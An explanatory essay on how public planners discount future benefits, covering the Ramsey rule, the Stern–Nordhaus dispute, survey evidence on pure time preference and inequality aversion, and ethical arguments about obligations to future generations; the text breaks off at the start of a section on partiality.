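# Choosing one public policy when people disagree about the value of the future

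## The planner's problem and the two values in dispute

Governments often have to weigh costs that people bear now against benefits that other people will receive decades or centuries later, as with flood barriers, nuclear waste stores and carbon taxes. This is difficult partly because the effects are hard to forecast and partly because the choice is a moral one. Informed people disagree widely about how much the welfare of later people should count beside the welfare of people alive today, and about how much an extra pound is worth to descendants who will probably be richer. A government still has to adopt one policy for all of them. Economists call whoever makes that choice the planner, who in theory is an idealised, benevolent decision-maker but in practice is a government, usually a finance ministry working from a manual.

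Suppose a planner can spend money this year on a barrier that will prevent $1 million in flood damage a hundred years from now. The planner needs to know how much the barrier is worth today.

### Present value and the social welfare function

The usual method is to convert the future benefit into its present value, the sum today that the planner regards as equally good. If the planner marks down future benefits at a yearly rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years has the present value

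B / (1 + r)^t

The social discount rate, r, applies to consumption benefits, meaning goods and services valued at constant prices, so it is separate from any correction for inflation. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British finance ministry's guidance for appraising public projects, sets r at 3.5% for the first thirty years. At that rate, a benefit of a million pounds has a present value of about 709,000 pounds if it is ten years away and 356,000 if it is thirty years away. Officials add up the present values of a project's benefits and subtract those of its costs to get its net present value, which is positive when the benefits outweigh the costs.

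Because discounting compounds, a disagreement about r that hardly matters for a ten-year project can decide whether a hundred-year project goes ahead. A million dollars received in ten years is worth about $820,000 today at 2% and $676,000 at 4%. If the money arrives in a hundred years, it is worth about $138,000 today at 2% and $20,000 at 4%.

One tradition reads r off market interest rates. The other derives it from a social welfare function, a rule that ranks whole outcomes for society by giving each a number. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, sets out the version that most of the literature uses. For each year, take the welfare that an average person gets from that year's consumption, shrink it according to how late the year comes, and add up the results. With a constant population this gives

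W = U(c₀) + U(c₁)/(1 + δ) + U(c₂)/(1 + δ)² + …

Here c is consumption per person in each year, U converts consumption into welfare, and δ sets how quickly the weight on future welfare shrinks. The formula combines health, leisure and clean air into one quantity called consumption. It also treats everyone alive in a given year as equally well off, a simplification that Greaves considers far from harmless.

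### The Ramsey rule, term by term

Suppose the planner takes one unit of consumption from people this year and invests it, so that people next year receive 1 + r units. To leave W unchanged, r must make up for two things. Next year's welfare may count for less because it comes later, and next year's people may be richer, so an extra unit adds less to their welfare.

The rate of pure time preference, δ, is the rate at which a planner discounts welfare solely because it comes later. If two people have identical lives, one now and the other 45 years from now, a planner with δ = 0 counts their welfare equally. At δ = 1.5% a year, the later person's welfare counts for about half as much, an example given in *Researchers find new way of valuing the welfare of future generations*, a notice from CCCEP, a British centre for climate economics. Welfare a century from now keeps 61% of its weight at δ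 = 0.5% and 0.3% at δ = 6%. The philosopher John Broome, in *Discounting the Future*, calls this pure discounting because it applies to well-being itself and not to money or goods.

δ must exclude other reasons for discounting the future. A planner may discount a benefit because a war or natural disaster could wipe it out before it arrives. That is a judgement about probability, and someone who holds that all welfare counts equally can make it too. HM Treasury uses separate rates of 0.5% for pure time preference and 1% for catastrophes and similar risks.

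The markdown for wealth has two ingredients. One is g, the yearly growth of consumption per person. The other is η (the Treasury writes μ), which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When someone's consumption rises by 1%, the value of a further unit to that person falls by about η per cent. If consumption grows at g a year, then, the value of an extra unit falls by about η × g a year. Adding the markdown for lateness gives the Ramsey rule:

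r = δ + η × g

The name comes from Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 asked how much of its income a nation should save. The economist Partha Dasgupta interprets the right-hand side as the rate at which it is ethically permissible to exchange consumption between one generation and the next. Markets and technology determine the feasible rate, which may be quite different.

With the British values, the discount rate is 0.5% + 1% for catastrophes + 1 × 2% for growth, or 3.5%. The Treasury discounts extra years of life at only 1.5%, leaving out the growth term, because a year of life does not lose value as incomes rise.

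The rule holds for projects too small to change the general path of consumption. For very large projects, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, recommends returning to an explicit analysis of welfare.

### What η measures

η is harder to picture than δ, and it helps to forget about time for a moment. Take a dollar from one person and give it to another who consumes half as much, but suppose that some of the money disappears on the way. How much can disappear before the transfer stops being worthwhile? In the standard function a dollar is worth 2^(−η) times as much to the richer person as to the poorer one, so the transfer is worth making as long as at least that fraction arrives. The economists Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, accordingly give the largest acceptable loss as

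1 − 2^(−η)

At η = 0 the planner tolerates no loss, because a dollar counts the same whoever has it. At η = 1 the planner accepts losing up to half the money, at η = 2 up to three quarters, and at η = 4 up to about 94%. Someone who would stop at a loss of 25% has an η of roughly 0.4. The test goes back to the "leaky bucket" that the economist Anthony Atkinson described in 1970, and it works for other income gaps. Greaves considers a transfer from a person with 50,000 pounds to one with 20,000, for which the tolerable loss at η = 1 is 60%.

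At 2% growth, consumption per person doubles in about 35 years, so people 35 years from now will be in the position of the richer person in the test. Even when δ is zero, a dollar they receive counts for half as much as a dollar today if η = 1, and a quarter as much if η = 2. As long as growth continues, a planner who cares more about inequality between generations will therefore spend less on the future, because future people will be richer. If growth turned negative, the effect would reverse.

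In the standard function, η also sets how much the planner dislikes inequality among people alive at the same time and how much the planner dislikes risk. There is no obvious reason to use one number for all three attitudes. In *Siblings, not triplets*, Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009) surveyed over 3,000 people about risk, income inequality across places and income inequality across time, and found the three attitudes only weakly correlated. A person's answer to the leaky bucket may therefore be a poor guide to their views on later generations. British practice has used separate values, 1 for discounting and 1.3 for weighting gains to richer and poorer people today. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both, largely for simplicity.

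The three jobs of η can also conflict. Raising η makes a planner less willing to pay for benefits to a richer future. But climate change may do its worst damage to poor people in poor countries, or in futures where growth has failed, and Greaves points out that a higher η gives those losses more weight. A fuller version of the Ramsey rule captures part of this by subtracting a term for uncertainty about growth, since a cautious planner wants to save in case growth disappoints. The correction can be modest. Millner and Heal report a calibration by the economist Christian Gollier with δ = 0, η = 2 and average growth of 2%, in which it lowers the recommended rate from 4% to 3.6%.

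### A million dollars in a hundred years

The flood barrier shows how much depends on the two values. In the table, growth is 2% a year with no uncertainty, and the discount rate compounds yearly.

| δ | η | Discount rate | Value today, in dollars, of a million dollars in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 138,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 3% | 52,000 |
| 0 | 2 | 4% | 19,800 |
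| 1% | 2 | 5% | 7,600 |
| 6% | 0 | 6% | 2,900 |
| 0 | 4 | 8% | 455 |
| 6% | 4 | 14% | 2 |

The top and bottom rows are Millner and Heal's example, and both pairs of values come from a survey of economists who had published on discounting. The two economists would value the same barrier at amounts that differ by a factor of about 500,000. (With continuous compounding, the lower amount is 83 cents.) This example is extreme, but a one-point change in η still changes the barrier's value about sevenfold in the middle rows, which are not extreme.

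The table also shows that the barrier's value depends on η as well as δ. A planner who gives the welfare of later people full weight (δ = 0) but sets η = 4 values the barrier at 455 dollars, which is less than a planner with δ = 6% and η = 0 would pay.

Agreement on a rate also doesn't show agreement on values. A French official report of 2005 used δ = 0 and η = 2, which at 2% growth gives 4%, close to the British 3.5%. If expected growth fell to 1%, the French values would give 2% and the British values 2.5%, so France would have the lower rate even though neither country had changed its values.

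### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

Growth is a factual matter, and people who disagree about it can look at the same evidence. Freeman and Groom argue that the Treasury's 2% is out of date because it reflects average British growth between 1949 and 1999, and they recommend 1.5%, broadly in line with official long-term forecasts. Whether pure time preference (δ) should be zero or positive depends, on their account, on what one takes "welfare" to mean. With η = 1, cutting g from 2% to 1.5% lowers the discount rate by half a percentage point, and so does cutting δ from 0.5% to zero, but better forecasts could settle only the disagreement about growth.

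A disagreement is normative if it would remain once everyone agreed on all the facts. By that standard, disputes about δ are normative, and disputes about η mostly are. HM Treasury describes η as an indication of how the average person's well-being changes as consumption changes, which seems measurable, and cites estimates between 1 and 1.5. But a planner may also think that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone badly off, or that inequality is bad in itself, and measuring how consumption affects well-being would not settle those questions.

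Climate policy involves both kinds of disagreement. A climate-economy model is a set of equations that link production to emissions, emissions to temperature, and temperature to economic damage. The social cost of carbon is the present value of the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide causes. How much damage a degree of warming does is a hard factual question. But research that Millner and Heal cite finds that the warming from a tonne emitted today peaks after about ten years, and that 80% of the effect remains after a hundred. Two people who accept every equation in the same model could therefore still arrive at very different costs if they value the future differently.

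The best-known dispute of this sort was between Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, and the American economist William Nordhaus. Stern favoured much stronger early action. Greaves traces the difference almost entirely to their discount rates, 1.4% for Stern and 5% for Nordhaus. Stern used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and growth of 1.3%, while Nordhaus used δ = 1%, η = 2 and growth of 2%. If both had accepted 2% growth, their rates would have been 2.1% and 5%, and if both had accepted 1.3%, 1.4% and 3.6%. Agreeing about growth would thus have closed between a fifth and two fifths of the gap, depending on which forecast they shared. The share varies because η multiplies growth, so the factual and moral disagreements can't be fully separated. On either forecast, most of the gap comes from δ and η.

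Some choice of δ and η will justify almost any long-run policy, but Millner and Heal think it too pessimistic to conclude that economics has little to offer here. They are also unpersuaded by economists who insist that one pair of values is correct and everyone else is mistaken, because many careful people hold each view. If Millner and Heal are right that some of the disagreement is in good faith and will last, a government that must approve or refuse the barrier, and set one price on carbon, cannot wait for it to end. The question is what a planner may do while δ and η are contested.

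## How much people differ, and what explains it

Like Stern and Nordhaus, specialists in discounting differ widely on both δ and η. So does the public, as far as anyone has measured it. It is harder to establish how much of this variation is moral disagreement, because people also differ in what they earn, how long they expect to live and how rich they think their descendants will be.

### Economists who work on discounting

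The most detailed evidence on specialists comes from Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*. They found 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000, and wrote to all of them in 2014. 185 replied with numbers. The questionnaire asked them to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects that affect later generations, and to give a single global figure for each of δ, η and growth over a horizon of more than a hundred years. It asked separately for their recommended discount rate, so they did not have to accept the rate that the Ramsey rule produced from their other answers.

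| | Most common answer | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0 to 8% |
| Inequality aversion (η) | 1 | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth per person (g) | 2% | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2% to 5% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2% | 2.3% | 0 to 10% |

About 38% of respondents chose a δ between 0 and 0.1%, roughly the position of Ramsey and Stern, while a long tail of others chose much higher values. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, had written in 2014 of a broad consensus for a δ at or near zero, but Drupp and colleagues could not confirm this.

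Respondents did agree a good deal on the discount rate itself. They also gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending, and for 77% of them that range included 2%, more than for any other rate. For 92%, the range overlapped with the interval from 1% to 3%. This seems like close agreement compared with an earlier survey by the economist Martin Weitzman, whose respondents gave rates from −3% to 27%. But the difference between 1% and 3% is still large over long periods. The flood barrier is worth $370,000 at 1% and $52,000 at 3%.

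The respondents also reached similar rates from different values. When Drupp and colleagues put each person's own δ, η and growth forecast into the Ramsey rule, the average result was about 3.5%, more than a point above the average recommendation. Only 36 people recommended the rate that the rule gave for their own inputs. Many respondents explained the gap in their comments. Some wanted a lower rate because growth is uncertain or because unspoiled nature will become scarcer, and others wanted a higher one because public money could earn more elsewhere. On average, respondents whose δ was one point higher recommended a rate only about a third of a point higher, and η on its own had no significant relation to the recommendation.

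The sample may not represent the profession well. Of the people who gave numbers, 167 were men and 16 were women, and only 14 worked outside Europe and the Americas. Those who answered the first email had an average δ of 0.73%, against 1.27% for those who needed a reminder. The researchers later persuaded twelve people who had ignored the survey to give a figure, and their average was 1.46%. Twelve answers are not many, but the pattern suggests that economists who care most about the distant future were quickest to reply. If so, the profession's average δ may be somewhat higher than the table shows.

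### Patience in the general population

A planner acts for a whole population, and economists are an unrepresentative sample of it. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that researchers could ask living people how they would treat later generations, but that in practice researchers choose a discount rate themselves.

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes the Global Preference Survey, the largest body of evidence on the public. The survey covers 80,000 people in 76 countries that hold about 90% of the world's population. Respondents said whether they would rather receive a payment today or a larger one in twelve months, assuming no inflation. The researchers then raised or lowered the later amount depending on the answer, and after five rounds they knew roughly what later amount each person valued the same as the payment today. They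 combined this with people's ratings of their own willingness to give something up now for a greater benefit later. The resulting index of patience has a world average of zero and is measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread.

The United States, Canada and Australia score 0.73 above the world average for patience, and Western Europe scores 0.49 above it. South and East Asia is at the average, and South America is 0.21 below. These gaps are substantial, but differences between countries account for only 13.5% of the variation between individuals. Some of the rest is noise, because people give different answers when asked the same question twice. Falk and colleagues are confident that the share due to countries would still be below half after a correction for noise. A national government will therefore find most of the world's range of patience among its own citizens.

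The index doesn't give a value of δ. *Towards a representative social cost of carbon* (2024) therefore rescales it so that its 5th and 95th percentiles match those of the economists whom Drupp and colleagues surveyed. This keeps people in the same order as the index but takes the spread in percentage points from the economists, so it leaves open whether the public disagrees more than the experts do.

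Other research does produce yearly rates, and they are high. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) cites a 2022 estimate that adults discount their own future at about 33% a year on average, while none of the economists recommended more than 10%. At 33%, a million dollars due in thirty years is worth about $190 today.

### Impatience about one's own life

A planner would be wrong to read 33% as the public's view of later generations, because in the usual experiment the person who gives up money today is the one who receives more next year, whereas a flood barrier takes money from some people to protect others. Someone who spends all their pay the day it arrives mainly harms themselves later, and may still think it wrong to leave nuclear waste for strangers to deal with. A careful saver may be thinking only of their own comfortable retirement.

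Choices about money also depend on circumstances unrelated to δ. A tenant who is behind on the rent and can't borrow will take the payment today, however much they care about next year. So may someone who expects a large pay rise, since extra money will matter less to them once they are richer. This second effect is the growth term of the Ramsey rule, applied to one person. Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, tried to remove it by telling people to suppose that their income and spending would be the same next year, then repeated the choice for a year in which income doubled. The Global Preference Survey told people to ignore inflation but did not tell them to assume a constant income, so its index mixes impatience with financial need and expected changes in income.

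Differences in age also make it harder to measure how much people value the future. *Time Preference and Tax Burden Acceptance* (2026) reports a survey in which thousands of people in Japan stated the highest consumption tax they would accept today. They were asked to suppose that the rate would reach 40% in thirty years, and that each point added now would take a point off it then. A thirty-year-old can expect to pay at both dates, but an eighty-year-old will almost certainly pay only at the earlier one. An eighty-year-old who accepts a high tax today is therefore giving money to others, while one who accepts only a low tax may be doing so just because of their age.

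When researchers ask people directly about future generations, they seem far less indifferent than the money experiments suggest. *Do people favour policies that protect future generations?* (Graham, 2017) reports a British survey that tested the common assumption that the public gives much more weight to its own welfare than to later generations' welfare. The results were evidence against the assumption and suggested that many people care about future generations. *Responsibility to future generations* draws on four surveys in 34 countries and likewise finds that people care about later generations even at some cost to the present. The strength of that concern is less certain. In further European surveys of nearly 42,000 people, from 1988 and 2008, the share who expressed it ranged from 25% to 79%. Some of that range comes from differences in method, since one survey noted whether people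 mentioned future generations unprompted and another gave them a checklist.

People also agree that the future matters more readily than they give something up for it. A German survey, *Who cares for the future?* (2023), set the needs of future generations against the acute needs of citizens today and found significant but not overwhelming support for putting the future first.

Private patience still matters to public choices. *Discounting versus risk aversion* estimates individual discount rates from people's stated choices and finds that those with lower rates would pay more for policies to limit climate change, possibly because people expect to enjoy some of the benefits themselves. A cleaner test would use choices that don't affect the respondent's own interests. Researchers at Stanford and Harvard have registered such an experiment, *Positive Time Preference and Intergenerational Equity*,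 in which participants decide how many meals for homeless people and how much clean water to donate now or in twenty years. The researchers will compare these choices with those participants make for themselves. The registry lists the project as in development.

### Risk, inequality today and inequality over time

Similar problems arise with η. Atkinson and colleagues found that attitudes to risk, to inequality today and to inequality over time are only weakly related, and later studies with different methods support this.

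Kimball and colleagues used a 2005 telephone survey of 278 Americans, and asked 207 of them the same questions again six months later to see how steady the answers were. To measure aversion to inequality, they asked whether $1,000 would make a bigger difference to a family with the respondent's income than $4,000 would to a family with twice that income. Someone who finds the two equal has an η of 2, and someone who thinks the richer family would need $8,000 for an equal difference has an η of 3. For risk, people chose between a job with a guaranteed income and one that might raise or lower their income. For time, they chose between paying for a necessary purchase now and paying more for it in a year, with income either steady or doubling.

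The typical answers imply an η of 2 to 3 for inequality, about 5 for risk when the stakes are large, and about 0.6 for time. With 2% growth, the growth term of the discount rate would be 4% to 6% using the inequality answers, about 10% using the risk answers and just over 1% using the time answers. A planner who wants η to reflect public attitudes therefore still has to choose which of these attitudes to use.

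Individuals' attitudes to inequality, risk and time are also weakly related, if at all. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between inequality aversion and risk aversion was around 0.3, and attitudes to time had almost no relation to either. Careless answering can't easily explain this, because answers to two different ways of asking about inequality correlated at 0.84, and answers to two ways of asking about risk at 0.87. However, the sample is small, and the time questions concern one person's spending at dates a year apart, which is quite different from inequality between generations.

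Kimball and colleagues were surprised to find that people disagreed less about inequality than about anything else they measured. The method may partly explain this. The survey first asked whether $1,000 is worth more to a poor family than to a rich one, and the analysis excluded anyone who said no, which removed the people with the lowest η. The wording also matters, because the survey asked how much difference money makes to a family, not whether badly off people deserve priority. Questions about wellbeing itself, like those YouGov asked adults for *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026), come closer to addressing priority.

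Venmans and Groom (2021), in *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment*, compared attitudes to inequality between places and between dates more directly. They asked 363 students to act as officials at an environmental agency. In one task, a sand company wanted to close some forest to the public, either in a region with 15% forest cover or in one with 10%. A student might choose between closing ten football pitches of forest in the more forested region and closing one in the other. The researchers then enlarged the smaller closure step by step until the student switched. In other tasks, one closure happened now and the other in twenty years, and forest cover grew, shrank or stayed the same between the two dates. The tasks in which forest cover stayed the same isolate δ, because people at both dates have the same amount of forest.

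The students' average η was 2.9 when they compared regions today, 2.0 when they compared the present with a future that had less forest, and 1.4 when the future had more. The better-off side always had about 50% more forest, so they counted a loss on the worse-off side as 3.2 times as bad when comparing regions, but only 1.8 times as bad when the future had more forest. They also applied a lower δ to losses than to gains, which the Ramsey rule doesn't allow for. Venmans and Groom had to discard about a quarter of the results as inconsistent, even though each student had half an hour of preparation, but they got similar results when they repeated the experiment with 183 others.

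If the same pattern held for income, it would matter a great deal to a planner. With δ at zero and growth of 2%, the flood barrier is worth about $3,600 if η is 2.9 and about $63,000 if η is 1.4. Under the standard function, someone who strongly favours redistribution today would have to accept the lower figure, but these students seem not to have reasoned that way. People in the climate study *Discounting versus risk aversion* also departed from the function. The more they disliked risk, the more they would pay to limit climate change, perhaps because they saw the policy as insurance. Under the basic Ramsey rule, a higher η would make them willing to pay less as long as the economy grows.

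### What explains the differences

Richer and better educated people tend to be more patient. In the Global Preference Survey, people who rated their mathematical ability at the top of the scale scored roughly 0.3 standard deviations higher on patience than people who rated it at the bottom, and the relationship was positive in almost every country. Concern for later generations is less closely related to income, with only a weak positive link to socio-economic status across the 34 countries. *Responsibility to future generations* connects this link with earlier research on how the stress of poverty makes it hard to plan ahead. Causation may also run the other way, since patient people save more and stay in education longer, which tends to make them richer. In the American survey, views on inequality today hardly varied with income.

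Evidence on age is mixed. Patience about money peaks in middle age in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and declines steadily with age elsewhere. In Germany, older people and women gave less support to the needs of future generations, but across the 34 countries age and gender made almost no difference. Having children and grandchildren may also explain some of the differences between people. *Society actually does want policies that benefit future generations*, an article in The Conversation about the British survey, suggests that ties to younger relatives and a wider social ethic lie behind some of the support the survey found. This interpretation is plausible, but the article does not test it. Parents also differ from one another. Kimball and colleagues asked 97 people with grown children whether they would give a poorer child 5% of their income, with and without a tax subsidy. Their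 responses to the subsidy varied more from person to person than any other attitude in the study.

Culture and history are linked to patience mainly at the level of national averages. Patience is higher in countries with more individualist cultures (a correlation of 0.65) and larger Protestant populations (0.45), and in those further from the equator (0.48). It is lower where family ties are strong (−0.57), which counts against treating patience about money as a stand-in for concern about descendants. All these comparisons rest on 76 countries at most, and patient countries are also richer, so it is hard to tell which trait explains the differences. The comparisons also bear only on the modest part of the variation that lies between countries.

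Some apparent differences in values are really differences in expectations. Among the economists, 28 forecast long-run growth above 2%, 55 forecast less than 1.3%, and three expected consumption per person to shrink. With η at 1, the gap between the most and least optimistic forecasts changes the discount rate by seven percentage points. Among the public, Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues show in *How much do we value future generations?* that a significant part of people's apparent lack of concern comes from doubt that government action will deliver the promised benefits. A voter who rejects a carbon tax for that reason may still have a δ of zero.

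Another explanation is that concern fades with social distance. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* describes people in the distant future as the ultimate outgroup, strangers who can't repay a kindness or punish a wrong, and predicts that altruism towards them falls as they become more remote. Under pure time preference with a δ of 1%, someone born 300 years from now counts for 37% as much as someone born 200 years from now. If social distance matters instead, those two strangers should count about equally, and the big drop should come somewhere between one's own grandchildren and people one will never meet. We can't tell the two patterns apart using surveys that ask about "future generations" in general.

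Another possible explanation is moral conviction, which psychologists have tried to measure with a questionnaire called the Longtermism Beliefs Scale. Its items come from philosophers who argue for equal concern for present and future people. *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* describes how researchers use the scale to identify people who care about distant generations as well as near ones. Political ideology is a less reliable predictor of concern for the future. Left-wing voters in Germany gave the future more support, but the correlation with ideology across the 34 countries was negligible. The Germans had to choose between the future and urgent needs today, which may bring out party differences that a less stark choice would miss.

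The economists provide the best evidence that moral views matter in their own right. Drupp and colleagues asked them how far a discount rate should rest on justice towards future generations and how far on forecast returns to financial assets. Most wanted some of each, but the estimates imply that someone who relied entirely on justice would recommend a rate two percentage points lower than someone who relied entirely on returns. Poverty, borrowing limits and short life expectancy can't explain much of this gap, because respondents were advising on a rate for the whole world and stood to gain nothing from the answer. Some may have reported the δ they thought ordinary people have, and others the δ they thought right. They also disagree about whether a planner should copy what people do or start from what is just.

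## Choosing one set of values on ethical or market grounds

A planner who thinks there is a right answer about how to value the future can act on it. The planner might start from justice, look for the best-supported moral values and apply them to everyone, or start from how people behave and apply a discount rate taken from the market. Either way, many citizens will live under a policy whose values they reject.

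Choosing one set of values can be reasonable even when people disagree, because governments don't usually weaken a principle of justice in proportion to the number of people who oppose it. If a tenth of voters wanted the courts to give women less protection, a minister who believed in equal protection would not reduce it by a tenth. Some people who favour a δ of zero apply the same reasoning to later generations. The economists Christian Gollier and James Hammitt have likened discounting for lateness to racism and sexism, according to a review of the debate from the Cato Institute, an American think tank. Supporters of a market rate also claim to protect later people, who lose out if a government invests poorly on their behalf.

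### The argument from impartiality

Nobody chooses when to be born, and being born later doesn't make someone's pain milder or their needs less pressing, so a planner seems to have no reason to give their welfare less weight. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, bases this argument on universalizability, the principle that a moral judgement may treat people differently only because of some morally relevant property. Distance in time does not seem to be such a property, but wealth is, so Arrow finds the growth term of the Ramsey rule fairly uncontroversial.

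Millner and Heal trace the argument against pure time preference back to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick and to Ramsey, who called such preference "ethically indefensible". Broome and Stern defend the argument today. It has support outside the British utilitarian tradition, to which Nordhaus has attributed Stern's position. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, points out that John Rawls, perhaps the most prominent critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, also rejected discounting welfare for time alone. Governments sometimes act as if they agree. Arrow notes that rules requiring nuclear waste stores to stay sealed for ten thousand years imply almost no discounting, since even a modest rate would give virtually no weight to deaths more than a few centuries away.

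Treating generations impartially doesn't settle how much each should save. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, observes that a planner could try to make the poorest generation as well off as possible. That rule doesn't favour any date either, but if growth continues, the present generation is the poorest, so under the rule it should consume more and save less.

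Impartiality does not determine η either. Dasgupta compares a person who lives on $360 a year with one who lives on $36,000. At η = 1, losing 1% of income is equally bad for both. At η = 2, a 1% loss for the poorer person is as bad as a 50% loss for the richer one. Dasgupta accepts Stern's near-zero δ but argues for an η of 2 to 3 or perhaps higher, which greatly reduces what the present owes to richer descendants.

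### How much the present would have to give up

Suppose the present generation enjoys 100 units of welfare, and a project would take all of it to give each later generation an extra hundredth of a unit. With δ = 0, the project is worthwhile once more than 10,000 generations benefit. Millner and Heal point out that, however small the gain, some number of beneficiaries will outweigh the loss of everything the present generation has. A positive δ limits the total value of the later gains. If generations are thirty years apart and δ is 0.1% a year, a hundredth of a unit for every later generation, for ever, is worth about a third of a unit today, so the planner would reject the project.

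Economists often make the same objection by working out how much an impartial planner would tell people to save. In the simplest model, capital earns a fixed return r and the economy grows only because people save. If they save a share s of their income, growth is s × r. Putting that into the Ramsey rule gives the best share to save:

s = (r − δ) / (η × r)

With δ = 0 this becomes 1/η, whatever the return, as Ramsey found in 1928. Arrow cites estimates that put η at 1.5 or less, so people would have to save at least two thirds of their income, which he calls an "unacceptable strain on the present generation". Stern's values imply saving even more, 97.5% of income at a return of 4%, a figure Dasgupta used against the Stern Review. Millner and Heal give a similar figure, 97.6% for δ = 0, η = 2 and a return of 5%, but this is the share of total wealth carried forward each year, which means saving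 about half of income.

A positive δ lowers the savings rate but still leaves it high. Arrow tentatively recommends a δ of 1%, which, with η = 1.5 and a 4% return, lowers the rate from 67% to 50%. These rates are high largely because the model assumes that nobody gets richer without saving and that extra capital never becomes less productive. When Nordhaus put Stern's values into a fuller model of the world economy, the savings rate almost doubled and consumption fell by about 14%, or $6 trillion a year. That is a heavy burden, but far lighter than saving 97.5% of income. Arrow anticipates the objection that his simplest example is artificial, and replies that a sound way of ranking futures should give acceptable answers for any possible set of options, including unrealistic ones.

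Nordhaus offers an example closer to climate policy, and Rendall (2019) quotes its later version in *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy*. A small "wrinkle" in the climate will reduce consumption per person from $130,000 to $129,870, starting in two centuries and lasting for ever. On Stern's values, it would be worth cutting today's consumption from $10,000 to $4,400 for one year to prevent this. At η = 1, a loss of 0.1% is equally bad at any income. At δ = 0.1%, welfare in two hundred years keeps 82% of its weight, and all the years from then on together count for as much as 820 years at full weight. The planner is therefore comparing the equivalent of 820 yearly losses of 0.1% with a 56% cut for one year now.

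Raising either δ or η removes most of the sacrifice. If δ rises to 1.5% and η stays at 1, the planner should give up about $34. If δ stays at 0.1% and η rises to 2, the sacrifice is about $590, because the people who benefit are thirteen times as rich. Dasgupta prefers raising η, which keeps nearly equal weight on each generation's welfare.

Rendall shows that neither remedy is complete. Suppose people shrink to a height of five inches, so the earth can hold far more of them. At a discount rate of 4%, a benefit of $130 in two hundred years is worth about five cents today. But if the future population were more than 108,000 times today's, those five cents would add up to more than $5,400 for each person now alive, and the planner would still have to demand the sacrifice. The objection is therefore to adding up small gains without limit, which a planner with a positive δ may also do.

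### Diamond's theorem

The economist Peter Diamond published a more abstract objection in 1965. It concerns futures that never end, in which there is always another generation and no generation's welfare can exceed some fixed limit. A planner might want a ranking of such futures to meet four conditions:

- It compares every pair of futures, and does so consistently: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
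- If no generation is worse off in A than in B, and at least one is better off, then A is better. This is the strong form of the Pareto principle.
- If a finite number of generations swap their levels of welfare, the result is exactly as good as before. This is the condition of equity.
- Very small changes in every generation's welfare never cause a sudden jump in the ranking. This is the condition of continuity.

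Diamond proved that no ranking can meet all four. The difficulty arises, for example, when futures are ranked by total welfare. With δ = 0, the total is infinite whether every generation has one unit of welfare or two, so comparing totals can't rank the second future higher. With any positive δ, both totals are finite and the second is larger. The theorem also rules out rankings that don't add up welfare.

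An impartial planner can respond by giving up the first condition and accepting a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of futures unranked. The planner could still rank the two futures just described, since every generation is better off in the second. Another response is that humanity will almost certainly die out, so the future is not endless. Millner and Heal accept this, but object that when δ is zero the ranking may depend heavily on the end date the planner assumes.

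Stern avoids picking a date by using a δ of 0.1%, which stands only for the yearly chance that humanity becomes extinct. With such a chance, expected total welfare is finite, but the result depends heavily on a guess about the size of the risk. A risk of 0.1% a year implies roughly a 10% chance of extinction each century and an expected future of about a thousand years, while a risk of 0.01% implies about ten thousand years. The theorem doesn't support a substantial δ either, because a rate of a millionth of a per cent would be enough to avoid its conclusion.

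### Obligations to oneself

Arrow accepts that impartial morality treats all generations alike, but he denies that people must always obey it in full, because they also have obligations to themselves. He draws on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that people may give their own interests more weight than an impartial observer would.

In Arrow's version, each generation gives its own welfare extra weight and treats all later generations equally. But each generation controls only its own saving, and knows that the next will also favour itself. Arrow argues, following work by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, that when every generation saves with this in mind, the economy follows roughly the path it would follow if everyone discounted at a steady rate. He takes this as a foundation for a positive δ. The foundation seems weak, because the argument describes how generations that favour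 themselves would behave, while each of them would still want all later generations to count equally.

Rendall thinks Scheffler's idea can justify refusing an extreme sacrifice only if it is modified. If people multiply their own interests by a fixed number, the interests of enough beneficiaries will still outweigh theirs. Rendall instead proposes that people may entirely disregard benefits to others who would be much better off anyway.

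Rendall imagines a patient, Bill, who learns that a computer error has led the health service to treat his rare disease and spare him a year of severe pain. The same money could have spared ten million people a day-long migraine. He thinks Bill may keep quiet. If the money could have saved ten million lives, Bill would have to speak up, because the others would then be worse off than he is.

For climate policy, this means that people today may refuse to pay to remove Nordhaus's wrinkle, but may not ignore futures in which warming leaves people poor. Rendall argues that economists get these futures wrong when they discount all damage because people will be richer on average. Even if there is only a 1% chance that climate change impoverishes our descendants, they are so numerous that the expected number of victims is enormous.

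It is also unclear whether a planner can use Bill's excuse. Rendall accepts that the health service may rightly choose to treat the migraines, even though Bill has no duty to volunteer. A government that acts for both present and future people is in the health service's position, and it could claim to be in Bill's only if it acted purely for its present citizens.

### Partiality towards one's own

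Parents care more about their own children than about strangers, and few people think this is wrong. Stern himself has described this kind of partiality as the only somewhat persuasive ethical argument for a positive δ, and Mogensen defends it.

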